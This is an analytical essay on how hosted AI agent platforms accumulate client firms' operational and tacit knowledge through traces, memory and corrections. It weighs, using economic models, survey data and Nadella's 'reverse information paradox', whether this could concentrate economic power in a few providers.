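# Agent platforms, their customers' operational knowledge and concentrated power

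## What agent platforms hold about the firms that use them

An agent platform is a hosted service on which a firm builds, runs and supervises AI agents connected to its own systems. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, looking something up, acting on what it finds, checking the result and choosing the next step. Firms use agents to answer customers, prepare monthly accounts, draft legal documents and repair software. To do this work well, an agent needs much of what an experienced employee has, including the procedures, the exceptions to them and some sense of what a good result looks like. The firm has to supply this knowledge, which its staff do by writing instructions, connecting databases and correcting the agent's mistakes. Much of this material ends up on computers run by the company that operates the platform, the provider.

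The operational knowledge that agent platforms hold about their customers might give a few providers a lasting informational advantage over whole industries, meaning useful knowledge that rivals and customers cannot get at similar cost. Such an advantage could grow into economic and political power. Whether this happens depends first on what the providers actually have.

### How an agent platform differs from a chatbot and from business software

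When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, a program sent in a prompt and got one completion back, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). A developer who wanted an agent had to write a loop that asked the model what to do, ran the tool it picked, fed the result back and repeated. On a hosted platform, the provider runs that loop and supplies a place for the agent's code to run, a store for passwords and a record of everything that happened. The customer defines the task, the tools and the limits.

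An agent platform can hold more about how a firm makes decisions than ordinary business software does. Salesforce stores sales records and Workday stores personnel records, which people read to make decisions. Agents can now do part of that reading and deciding. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) describes agents that operate programs like these themselves, possibly without any employee logging in. For example, a claims database shows that an insurer paid $4,200. An agent platform can also hold the list of documents the agent consulted, the amount it first proposed, the adjuster's change to that amount and, if the adjuster typed one, the reason.

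### The parts of a platform, seen from a claims department

A hypothetical insurer sells home policies and runs its claims department through agents. When a customer reports a burst pipe, an agent reads the claim form and photographs, looks up the policy, compares the damage with the insurer's rules, calculates an amount and drafts a letter. A human adjuster approves or changes the draft. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent pulls a customer's details, checks the policies, files the update and escalates only when necessary. OpenAI (2026) named the insurer State Farm among the first adopters of Frontier.

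The model does the reading and writing. It is the only part of the platform that by itself contains nothing particular to the insurer, because the insurer normally shares it with every other customer.

Connectors link the agent to the claims database, the policy archive and the email system, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A connector does not have to copy a whole database. In October 2026 OpenAI retired one family of connectors that synchronised company content, and directed customers instead to apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

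A skill is a package of instructions, files and scripts for one kind of task. The insurer's water-damage skill might contain a checklist, a table of repair costs and a letter template. OpenAI's related format, the plugin, can combine reusable instructions with connected apps. OpenAI is moving business customers from its older custom GPTs to plugins, and it plans to retire most custom GPTs on December 11, 2026.

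Memory is what an agent carries from one task to the next. In Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, memories are files that several agents can share across a firm, with a log of every change. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how Netflix's agents carry forward corrections that a person made during a conversation, so staff do not have to rewrite the instructions by hand. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of a feature called dreaming, which goes through past sessions on a schedule and extracts recurring mistakes, routines that agents converge on and preferences that a team shares. Dreaming comes close to automatically recording a department's unstated practices.

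The trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent read, did and produced, and how people corrected it. Anthropic's engineers build theirs as a log that the system only adds to. Long tasks involve more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model trims what it sees. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the log is kept whole because it is hard to tell in advance which details a later step will need. The full trace is therefore often longer than what the model saw at any one time.

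An evaluation set is a collection of tasks with grading rules that define what a firm counts as good work. On Anthropic's platform, a customer can write such rules for a task. A separate grader, which does not see the agent's reasoning, checks the result against the rules and sends it back if it falls short. The insurer's rules might require the amount to be within 5% of a senior adjuster's figure, and the letter to cite the right clause and be clear to the customer. The insurer can also run a new model on a few hundred old claims and use the same rules to check whether it does the job as well as the old one.

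Permissions determine which systems an agent may access and which actions need a person's approval. Together, they record who in the company has authority over what. In ChatGPT's agents for teams, customers can require approval before an agent edits a spreadsheet or sends an email, and administrators can inspect every agent's configuration and runs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

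### What has accumulated after a year

If the insurer handles 200 claims every working day, the platform will have about 50,000 traces after a year. The provider's systems will then store four kinds of material.

- Claim files. The agent reads them through connectors, and whatever it reads goes into the trace as the result of a tool call. An insurer that never uploads its database still leaves a copy of a good part of it in the log.
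- Written rules, in the form of skills and standing instructions: payment limits, checklists, the wording of refusals.
- Unwritten exceptions. The manual asks for a plumber's report on every burst pipe. In one mountain district the adjusters have skipped it every January for years, because plumbers there have no free days and the damage spreads while everyone waits. Nobody wrote this down. But adjusters keep striking the request out of the agent's drafts, and after a few dozen corrections the exception is in the agent's memory.
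- Grading rules for a good decision, along with the old claims on which the insurer tests them.

The third item is unusual because the insurer may have no other record of it. Wisedocs, which uses Claude agents to verify documents, reported that their memory had picked up common problems "including ones we didn't think about". This is some evidence that agents find such problems, but it comes from a testimonial on a product page and is little evidence of how often they do. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that it probably works at least sometimes. OpenAI makes the same promise to companies when it sells Frontier as a way to build "durable institutional memory".

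How much of this the provider holds depends on the product and the settings. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic holds most of it. The full event history sits on Anthropic's servers, and transcripts stay there until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. The service is not eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider keeps no customer content after responding. A customer can run the sandbox, the sealed-off space where the agent's code and files live, on its own machines. That keeps the working files off Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic still stores the transcripts. Customers can delete sessions at any time and export memories as files, and a developer who builds with Anthropic's software kit instead of the hosted service can store the session record locally. An insurer with a capable engineering team could keep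 most of the four items on its own systems, but it would have to do work that the hosted service otherwise handles.

A provider that stores customer data also does not necessarily look at it. Anthropic's engineers wrote that in an earlier design they effectively could not debug some failures, because the only way to investigate was to open a container that often held user data. At least in that case, the provider's staff treated the data it held as off limits.

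### Which platforms firms build on

Five providers matter most in late 2026. OpenAI has Frontier for large companies, workspace agents inside ChatGPT, and kits for developers. Anthropic has the Claude Platform, which includes Managed Agents. Google sells its Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft sells AI Foundry and Copilot Studio. Salesforce has Agentforce, which one of its executives called an "operating system for humans and agents" in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*. Unlike the model companies, Salesforce and Microsoft run their agents inside software that already stores their customers' records, so they held much of this information before any agent arrived.

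The best public figures on which agent platforms firms use come from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys corporate AI buyers monthly, but they are limited. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports the August survey of 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 162 that named a primary platform, 53 (33%) chose OpenAI, 39 (24%) Google, 18 (11%) Anthropic and 52 something else. Respondents selected themselves, and the sample leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

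These numbers are not reliable measures of market share. Microsoft led in February with 38.6%, according to VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models*, and again in the April–May wave. Anthropic led in June, Microsoft in July and OpenAI in August. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes an earlier wave of 107 firms, in which Microsoft's tools were in 70% of firms' systems, OpenAI's in 68% and Anthropic's in 47%. In the August wave, Microsoft's tools were in 31 of 168 firms' systems, or 18%. Customers do not leave a supplier that quickly, so the difference is almost certainly due to who answered. Marshall also attributes the changing leader to the changing sample.

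Despite the noise in the data, a few large companies probably hold most of the primary positions, and most firms probably use more than one provider. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 68% of primary positions in August, and 85% of firms in Plumb's wave used two or more platforms. An insurer that uses two may have its claims knowledge with one and its customer correspondence with the other, so that each has only a partial view, or it may have the same material with both.

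The survey is also a poor measure of stored knowledge. For OpenAI, it covers the Agents SDK or Responses API, which are tools for developers who write their own agents, but not Frontier. A firm can build everything on such tools and still keep much of the record itself. A count of who runs the control plane, the coordinating layer that determines which agents exist, what each may access and what happens when a step fails, would settle the matter. VentureBeat asked only where respondents expect the control plane to be by the end of 2026. In August, 26% said with a provider's managed service and 33% said in a mix of the provider's and outside software.

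### The argument in six steps

The case for worrying about all this is a chain. For the insurer and its provider it runs as follows.

1. The provider holds the knowledge: the claim files, the rules, the exceptions and the grading rules.
2. The provider can learn from it, which depends on the contract's terms on training as well as on technique.
3. What it learns is useful beyond this one insurer, and other companies would find it hard to match.
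4. The insurer and its peers cannot easily leave. Replacing even the model alone in a working system usually takes weeks, as Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, found.
5. The provider can use the advantage in the insurance industry, for instance by selling its own claims service, or over it, by setting the terms on which insurers get theirs.
6. The result amounts to concentrated power, the ability of a few actors to determine outcomes for many others who cannot refuse, leave or hold them to account.

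Each step can fail independently. The insurer might keep its traces on its own servers, or the provider might hold everything under a contract that stops it from learning anything. The provider might learn a great deal about frozen pipes in one mountain district, which is no use to an insurer in Florida, or learn things that every other provider has also learned from its own insurers. Customers might find switching providers tedious but affordable. A provider with a real advantage might not use it, because entering insurance means meeting capital requirements and dealing with regulators, and because its other customers would notice. And it would be ordinary commercial success if a provider made a lot of money in claims handling while insurers could still switch to its rivals or take it to court.

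A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read from start to finish. Someone who gave every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the whole at about 26%. However, the steps affect each other. Customers who cannot leave keep supplying material, so a failure to keep step four in check makes steps two and three more likely. Some harm can also occur before the chain is complete. A provider that used one insurer's files to compete with that insurer would do damage without learning anything about the rest of the industry, and an insurer that cannot leave can face higher prices even if nobody at the provider ever opens a trace.

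## Operational knowledge and who can act on it

Operational knowledge is what a firm knows about how to do its work, including its procedures, the exceptions to them, its quality standards and the reasons behind its decisions. Raw data, such as the amount an insurer paid on a claim, records what happened without explaining how anyone decided. The distinction is not sharp, because a good analyst or model can often work out the rule from enough past cases.

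General expertise belongs to a trade, and people carry it from one employer to the next. For example, any competent adjuster can read a plumber's invoice. Language models have probably learned a lot of this expertise from public text, so a provider gains little by getting it from customers. A trade secret, in law, is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some operational knowledge qualifies, but a firm would struggle to protect a habit it has never noticed, and agents' memories can contain such habits.

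### Tacit knowledge and decisions on the spot

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) gives the example of a senior lawyer who has an instinct for complex cases but cannot turn it into rules. It also retells a story from the 1980s about engineers at Matsushita Electric who could not get the home bread-making machine they were designing to bake evenly. They X-rayed loaves kneaded by a machine and by a baker, but learned nothing they could use, because the finished loaf did not show what the baker's hands had done. A trace from an agent platform is better evidence than a loaf because it records the steps as well as the result, though only the steps that someone took on a computer.

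Written rules do not remove the need for this kind of knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real situations. Some tacit knowledge is merely unrecorded, like the insurer's habit of not asking for a plumber's report in January, and fits in one sentence once somebody notices it. The lawyer's instinct is harder to write down. Until recently, nobody could automate work that depended on such an instinct, because programmers had to spell out every step. Machine learning systems instead infer patterns from examples. What they learn is also hard to put into words, but Chatterji and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can pass on its tacit knowledge by copying them.

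In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that knowledge is hard to move. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts the debate. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek replied that no board could get that information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which trucks are travelling half empty or who has spare stock when a delivery fails. It goes out of date quickly, and people cannot put all of it into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it. He also doubted that a single mind could process all the information even if it had it.

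### A model in which AI moves knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion if AI removes both obstacles. One of their examples is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A party that owns assets could earn something even if negotiations broke down, so it gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. The efficient ownership arrangement is the one that produces the most in total.

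Suppose at first that knowledge is no obstacle. When headquarters runs the cafés together, coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager who owns her café and works alone achieves a fraction α of what the same effort would yield with headquarters' help. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive under central ownership is λ/6. Under local ownership it is 1/6 + α/2, where the second part comes from her ability to walk away with the café. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more if

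λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort at least 60% more productive. Central ownership can also be better below that threshold, because it gives headquarters more reason to invest.

Hayek's argument can be stated as a theorem if we now suppose that each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, the other café adds nothing when it bargains with one manager, so the coordination gain doesn't affect that bargain. Headquarters therefore has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés. The managers try harder if they own them, so local ownership is better.

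AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that digitises old records, learns from experts' transcripts and finds patterns that no person could list. If the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both it and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

The remaining obstacle is attention. If a franchise has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is sure to win when

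λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 20 cafés needs a λ above 6, but one that can follow all 100 with AI needs a λ of only about 1.2. So processing capacity can matter far more than local autonomy in this model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The model treats knowledge as either stuck in one person's head or fully transferable. Most firms that use agents are probably somewhere in between. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, that some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer, and that laws may require a human to decide. They expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That is reasonable if AI exceeds people at all cognitive work, as they assume, but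 it gives little indication of how long firms will remain in between.

### What the early evidence shows

Their most vivid case is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s built a system at headquarters that gave each shop instructions through the day on when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it.

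Large firms have also gained market share. In US retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Across the US private sector, the share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more than others.

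This is fairly good evidence that cheaper information can go together with centralisation, but weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the sales figures Walmart centralised were never tacit. Chains also grew because of buying power, cheap finance and acquisitions. Nearly all of the change came before generative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say these trends do not necessarily predict what more powerful AI will do.

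### Goldfarb's reply and the case for smaller firms

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI could centralise decisions in this way but argues that it could equally decentralise them. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers the local work. If AI makes headquarters' know-how transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can also flow out from headquarters, but they think headquarters still has the advantage where coordination matters a lot.

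Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and notes rapid adoption, with 40% of US adults aged 18 to 64 using generative AI by late 2024. This kind of decentralisation depends on wide access, which depends on regulation and on several competing models, ideally including open ones.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the cost of connecting many specialised suppliers. Connecting every pair of 100 suppliers takes 4,950 connections, while connecting each supplier to a shared standard takes only 100. Firms could then buy more of their work from small specialists instead of doing it themselves. Klein and Wieczorek expect this only in fields where knowledge changes quickly, replacing the main record-keeping system is cheap and a common standard is achievable. They warn that power would return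 to the centre if the standard became a proprietary gatekeeper, if checking work across suppliers became too expensive or if liability ended up in one place. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market, so they have an interest in the prediction coming true.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters. Linking each unit to a hub takes fewer links than connecting every pair. Both arguments rely on a hub, but they differ on who controls it. An open standard would leave the suppliers independent, while a company that owned the hub could set terms for all of them. In Goldfarb's examples of decentralisation, Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, thousands of sellers make their own decisions, but each is also a hub that a single company owns and runs.

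*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that one central system will always do better. It compares a single global AI system that pools what people know with several systems trained on local or specialised data. In its model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. The result is theoretical, but it gives some support to the idea that a firm's own system can stay useful beside a provider's much larger one.

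### When the knowledge goes to a supplier

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge moves up to a headquarters that can own the business, but on an agent platform it moves to an outside supplier that neither owns the customer's assets nor has the right to run them.

This makes the risk smaller in one way, because knowledge in the model is worth nothing without the business it applies to. A provider may know when an insurer skips the plumber's report, but it has no policyholders and no authority to settle a claim. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's slides for a September 2025 workshop state the basic rule of organisational design as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making". Using an outside provider breaks that rule, because the provider has some of the knowledge while the customer makes the decisions.

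But the model also assumes that every asset has exactly one owner, which is a poor fit for knowledge that people can copy. The insurer still has its rules after the provider stores them. If its contracts and the law allowed it, the provider could combine its copy with other assets, such as another insurer's claims department or one it had bought, and it would then not matter who owned the first insurer.

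A supplier can also gain influence without using the knowledge anywhere else. In this case, the firm is in the café manager's position and the provider is in headquarters' position. The firm owns all its assets, so it should have a strong fallback. But if many of its exceptions are recorded only in the memory of the provider's agents, it can do less on its own, and α falls. In the equations, the firm then gets a smaller share of what the two produce together and has less reason to improve its own methods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not analyse this case, and the inference depends on how easily the firm could use the same knowledge elsewhere.

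A customer can also keep the formal right to decide but exercise less control in practice. An adjuster who can reject any draft may stop reading drafts closely after a thousand good ones. The provider still has no right to settle claims, but its model and default settings then have more effect on how the insurer settles them.

### Whether software can pick up skilled workers' practice

All of this assumes that a system can learn what skilled people do and pass it on. The best evidence predates the current agent platforms. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US seller of business software. An outside AI company supplied a tool that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. The company built the tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language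 model, and trained it further on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers, who did not have to explain what they did.

Workers got the tool at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because training places and the budget were limited. During the study, 1,636 workers used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results with the change among workers who did not yet have access. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. Workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

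We would expect that pattern if the tool spreads the best workers' practices, since those workers already use them. The wording of low-skilled and high-skilled workers also became more alike after the tool arrived, and their similarity score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of conversation could have changed as well.

Part of the gain may have come from better English and less time spent searching for documents. GPT-3 already wrote fluent English, and the tool improved the workers' English, most of all in the Philippines. The study did not compare the tool with one trained without the top performers' chats, so we don't know how much of the 15% came from their know-how. At least some of it probably did, because a worker needs more than fluent English to diagnose a payroll problem.

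The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it cut chat times by about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common and 11% for the rarest. It often made no suggestion when it had too little data. A firm's unusual exceptions may therefore be harder to learn than its routine work, at least for systems that depend on many examples. An agent with memory can learn an exception from a single correction by a person, if the system records it.

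Workers followed only 38% of suggestions on average, but most groups followed more over time. The most skilled workers increased how often they followed suggestions as fast as everyone else, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They were still free to ignore the tool, which fits the concern that people can keep the right to decide but exercise it less.

In this case, the employer's know-how went to an outside supplier, which did the training. The results cover a single employer, however, so they do not show that the supplier could have used the same know-how for anyone else. They also concern a tool that makes suggestions, whereas agents increasingly take actions. Recent work on agents has looked more at whether workers will share their knowledge than at how well an agent performs with it. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had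 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources work through a realistic case. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from their answers, their reasoning and their chats with simulated coworkers. Of the 30 professionals asked to share this knowledge with AI systems, 23 (77%) agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 (97%) asked to share it with human professionals. The researchers did not test whether the extracted skills improved an agent's performance.

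### What workers keep when they leave

In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Aaron Crimmins, a privacy manager at SEGA of America, argues that this kind of capture takes something from workers. A lawyer who changes firms takes her legal judgment with her, but Crimmins says that one who has spent years shaping an agent leaves behind a working version of how she orders questions, handles doubt and records her reasons. She has to build it again at the next firm. Crimmins thinks this could discourage people from changing jobs.

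How much a worker can recover depends on where the knowledge is stored. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a support worker who replaces an AI reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs the correction. A quality team turns it into an example answer, and engineers use the original and corrected replies to train an add-on to the model, which later goes into a new assistant. The firm can find, copy or delete the correction while it is a log entry or an example answer, but once it is in the model's weights, nobody can reliably separate one worker's contribution from the rest. A rule that deletes logs after 90 days does not affect models already trained on them.

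The claim that workers lose a portable asset is only partly right, because they keep their knowledge. In the call-centre study, workers who had used the tool for a few months seemed to handle chats faster even when it was down, so some of them would leave with more skill than they had before. A departing expert does lose the tool she shaped, and she loses some bargaining power because her employer now needs her less. Neither Crimmins nor Ekelhart and colleagues present data on whether people change jobs less often as a result. Novices might find it easier to move, because they become productive sooner.

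Employers are in a similar position towards the provider. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the format of an agent's memory and the records of how it changed are internal to the provider's product. An employer that wants to give a departing worker her share of that memory, or to keep its own, may need the provider's help to find it.

Workers can respond by sharing less. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people in the AI group expected to lose more influence and control than people in the human group. Most agreed anyway, but the case was simulated and didn't involve their own employer. In daily work, a worker's correction can be recorded without anyone asking permission, and a worker who wants to withhold it may have to stop using the tool.

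A provider needs the cooperation of a customer's experienced staff because operational knowledge goes out of date. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models how firms capture senior staff's know-how. In the model, only a firm's own senior staff can improve what its AI tools can do on firm-specific work, and that capability decays towards zero as tasks change if the firm stops capturing what they know. A provider's record of last year's exceptions therefore loses value unless experienced people at the customer keep correcting the provider's agents. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a related danger, that people may stop making the effort that produces new general knowledge if agents give good enough advice.

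## Paying for AI with know-how

An insurer whose adjusters correct an AI agent every day pays the agent's provider a fee, and each correction may also give the provider know-how it can use. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that this know-how is worth more than the fee. He took the idea from a much older puzzle about how anyone can sell information.

### Arrow's information paradox

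In a 1962 paper on why free markets spend too little on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow described why information is hard to sell. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes his sentence that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". Suppose a consultant has worked out why an insurer overpays for water damage. The insurer cannot tell what the explanation is worth until it hears it, and then it no longer needs to pay, so a consultant who expects this may never do the work.

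Patents solve part of the problem because they let an inventor show an idea to a buyer and still stop the buyer from using it for free. Consultants rely on their reputation, on confidentiality agreements and on revealing only part of what they know before the client signs. These methods are imperfect, but many people make a living by selling advice, so the paradox makes information harder to trade but doesn't prevent the trade.

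Arrow also saw a conflict that patents do not remove. Once a piece of knowledge exists, society gets the most from it if everyone can use it for free, but then people have little reason to produce new knowledge.

### Nadella's reversal

Nadella published "The Reverse Information Paradox" on X on July 12, 2026. It reverses Arrow's information paradox, in which a seller has to give something away to make a sale. Nadella argues that the buyer gives away knowledge "just in order to use what they bought". The argument, as PPC Land quotes it at length, has five steps.

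1. A model becomes useful to a firm when the firm tells it what is particular to that firm, and more telling makes it more useful.
2. This knowledge is in what Nadella calls "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools agents use and especially the corrections people make.
3. The provider learns from the exhaust.
4. The customer learns very little about what the provider is learning, so the gap between them grows.
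5. Economic value therefore moves towards "the owners of the learning infrastructure" and away from the firms that created the knowledge.

His remedy is a boundary around each firm's data, traces and memory that nothing crosses without the firm's consent.

Nadella reached this position over about six months. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he described AI as a "complete inversion" of how information moves through a business, replacing slow, hierarchical processes. By June his concern had shifted from how knowledge moves within a firm to how it leaves. The blog post *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces most of an essay from June 14 in which he distinguished a firm's human capital, the knowledge and judgment of its people, from its "token capital", the AI capability it builds and owns. He proposed that a firm controls its own learning if it can replace a general model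 without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up around that model. He also compared the danger to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while GDP figures looked fine. The June essay already described models absorbing firms' expertise and turning it into a commodity, and the July essay explained how this might happen through a series of individual corrections.

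### Whether the knowledge has to stay with the provider

An agent settling a January claim needs to know that adjusters in one district skip the plumber's report. Reading that fact does not change the model's weights. The provider could delete it once the claim is settled, and the insurer could keep its own copy and send it again with the next claim. The agent therefore needs access to the information only during the task. Nadella's remedy depends on this, because no boundary would help if the provider had to keep the information permanently for the agent to use it.

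*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes where a provider stores data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with them, which the first step treats as a single question. Providers sometimes keep data for reasons unrelated to making the model useful. Inbenta's *Microsoft Bars Employees from Claude Fable 5 Over Anthropic Data Retention Rules* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and flagged content for up to two years, to check for misuse. Customers could still use other Claude models with zero data retention. A firm that wanted the newest model had to accept longer storage, so it did face a trade-off between performance and disclosure, though not for the reason Nadella gives.

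The second step is fairly safe, since the call-centre study suggests that ordinary records of work can carry at least some know-how.

The third step is weaker. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* summarises it as "Every fix teaches the model", which is wrong for most business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not by default train their models on data from customers with enterprise contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. An adjuster's correction can go into the memory of that insurer's agents without improving any other company's agents. Both providers do collect metadata about how customers use the service. OpenAI uses it to understand usage, and Anthropic describes its own as aggregated and anonymised. A provider might learn from such data that insurers use agents heavily for water damage,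 but probably not why an adjuster changed an amount.

Tom's Hardware adds that it is hard to find out exactly what the metadata contains. This supports Nadella's fourth step, since a customer has little way to check whether a provider has learned a lot or nothing. PPC Land points out that Nadella does not estimate how much knowledge moves, and he cites no research that measures it.

The last step also requires the provider to have some power over prices. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that there is little room for lasting profit in selling models alone, and predicts that AI labs will look for it in vertical integration, deployments embedded in their customers' operations, and switching costs. If that is right, a provider could learn a great deal and still have to sell cheaply because its rivals do. Learning may help a provider gain value, but competition probably has more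 effect on who ends up with it.

### Consultants, auditors and outsourcing firms

A Microsoft employee's blog post, *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella*, contrasts AI with older software, whose vendor learned nothing about the contracts a customer wrote in Word. Agent platforms do work for a firm, so they are more like the outside companies it hires than like older software. An outsourcing company that handles an insurer's claims needs to know the insurer's payment rules and exceptions, and it may also handle claims for the insurer's rivals. Auditors see the books of competing companies, and four firms audit nearly all of the largest listed companies in the United States. Clients hire management consultants partly for what the consultants learned from other clients.

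Firms have long disclosed know-how to suppliers, mostly without being ruined by it. One reason is that professional rules restrain some of these suppliers. An auditor who exploited a client's secrets could lose their licence, and since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. Like auditors, AI providers are subject to contract and trade secret law, but they have no professional licence to lose, and no comparable rule keeps them out of other lines of business.

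People also forget, so a platform can retain far more than a consultant, although the difference is one of degree. A consultant leaves after a few months with some documents and general impressions, and might remember that a client was relaxed about plumbers' reports. A platform can keep every step of 50,000 claims a year for as long as the insurer remains a customer, and copying the record costs almost nothing.

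As with consultants, some firms gain from leakage. An insurer with ordinary methods loses little and may learn better ones, while the insurer with the best methods has the most to lose. The call-centre tool likewise helped the least skilled workers most.

### A paradox or an incomplete contract

In Arrow's paradox, showing information to the buyer also delivers it. But in Nadella's case, an insurer can let a model read its exceptions without them reaching the provider's staff or next model, as long as the provider keeps its promises. The problem is therefore mostly an ordinary one of incomplete contracts, which leave out situations that matter or cover them in terms that nobody can check.

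AI contracts have gaps of both kinds. Fish (2026) points out in *Alex Karp was right* that AI companies' agreements give customers ownership of their inputs and outputs but don't say who owns the reasoning tokens, the text a model generates between the two. When an agent works through an insurance claim, that text could state the insurer's rules more clearly than anything the insurer has written down.

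Companies can quickly fix gaps in the wording of their terms once customers notice them. HubSpot, a marketing software company, published new terms on July 1, 2026. Customers asked how a setting for training HubSpot's AI on their data interacted with a separate feature that built a shared commercial dataset, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days, PPC Land reports. Promises that nobody can check are harder to fix. If a provider secretly learned from an insurer's traces, the insurer might notice only that next year's model handled water damage claims better, which could have many other causes.

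Part of Arrow's puzzle remains after the reversal. To bargain over the second payment, the insurer has to know what its traces are worth, which depends on how they differ from other insurers' traces. The provider may be able to see those differences but the insurer cannot, so the provider may be the only one who can value what the insurer is selling.

### What a firm does if its know-how leaks

A firm that expects leakage can withhold what it knows. Suppose sharing its fraud checks with the agent would save an insurer $200,000 a year, but a leak would cost it $600,000 a year. The insurer should share them only if it puts the chance of a leak below one in three. Above that, it withholds them and gives up the $200,000, even if the provider would never have misused them. The provider loses too, because its agent is worth less to the insurer. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to make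 promises that customers can believe.

Some firms already limit what they share with AI providers. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that some large customers restrict which models their staff may use and for which tasks. According to Inbenta, Microsoft kept Claude Fable 5 out of its employees' internal coding assistant while its lawyers assessed the data retention rules. Firms can also run open-weight models, which anyone may download, on their own machines. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that open models account for 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web hosting company. But these models are often much cheaper, so the figure is weak evidence that firms fear leaks.

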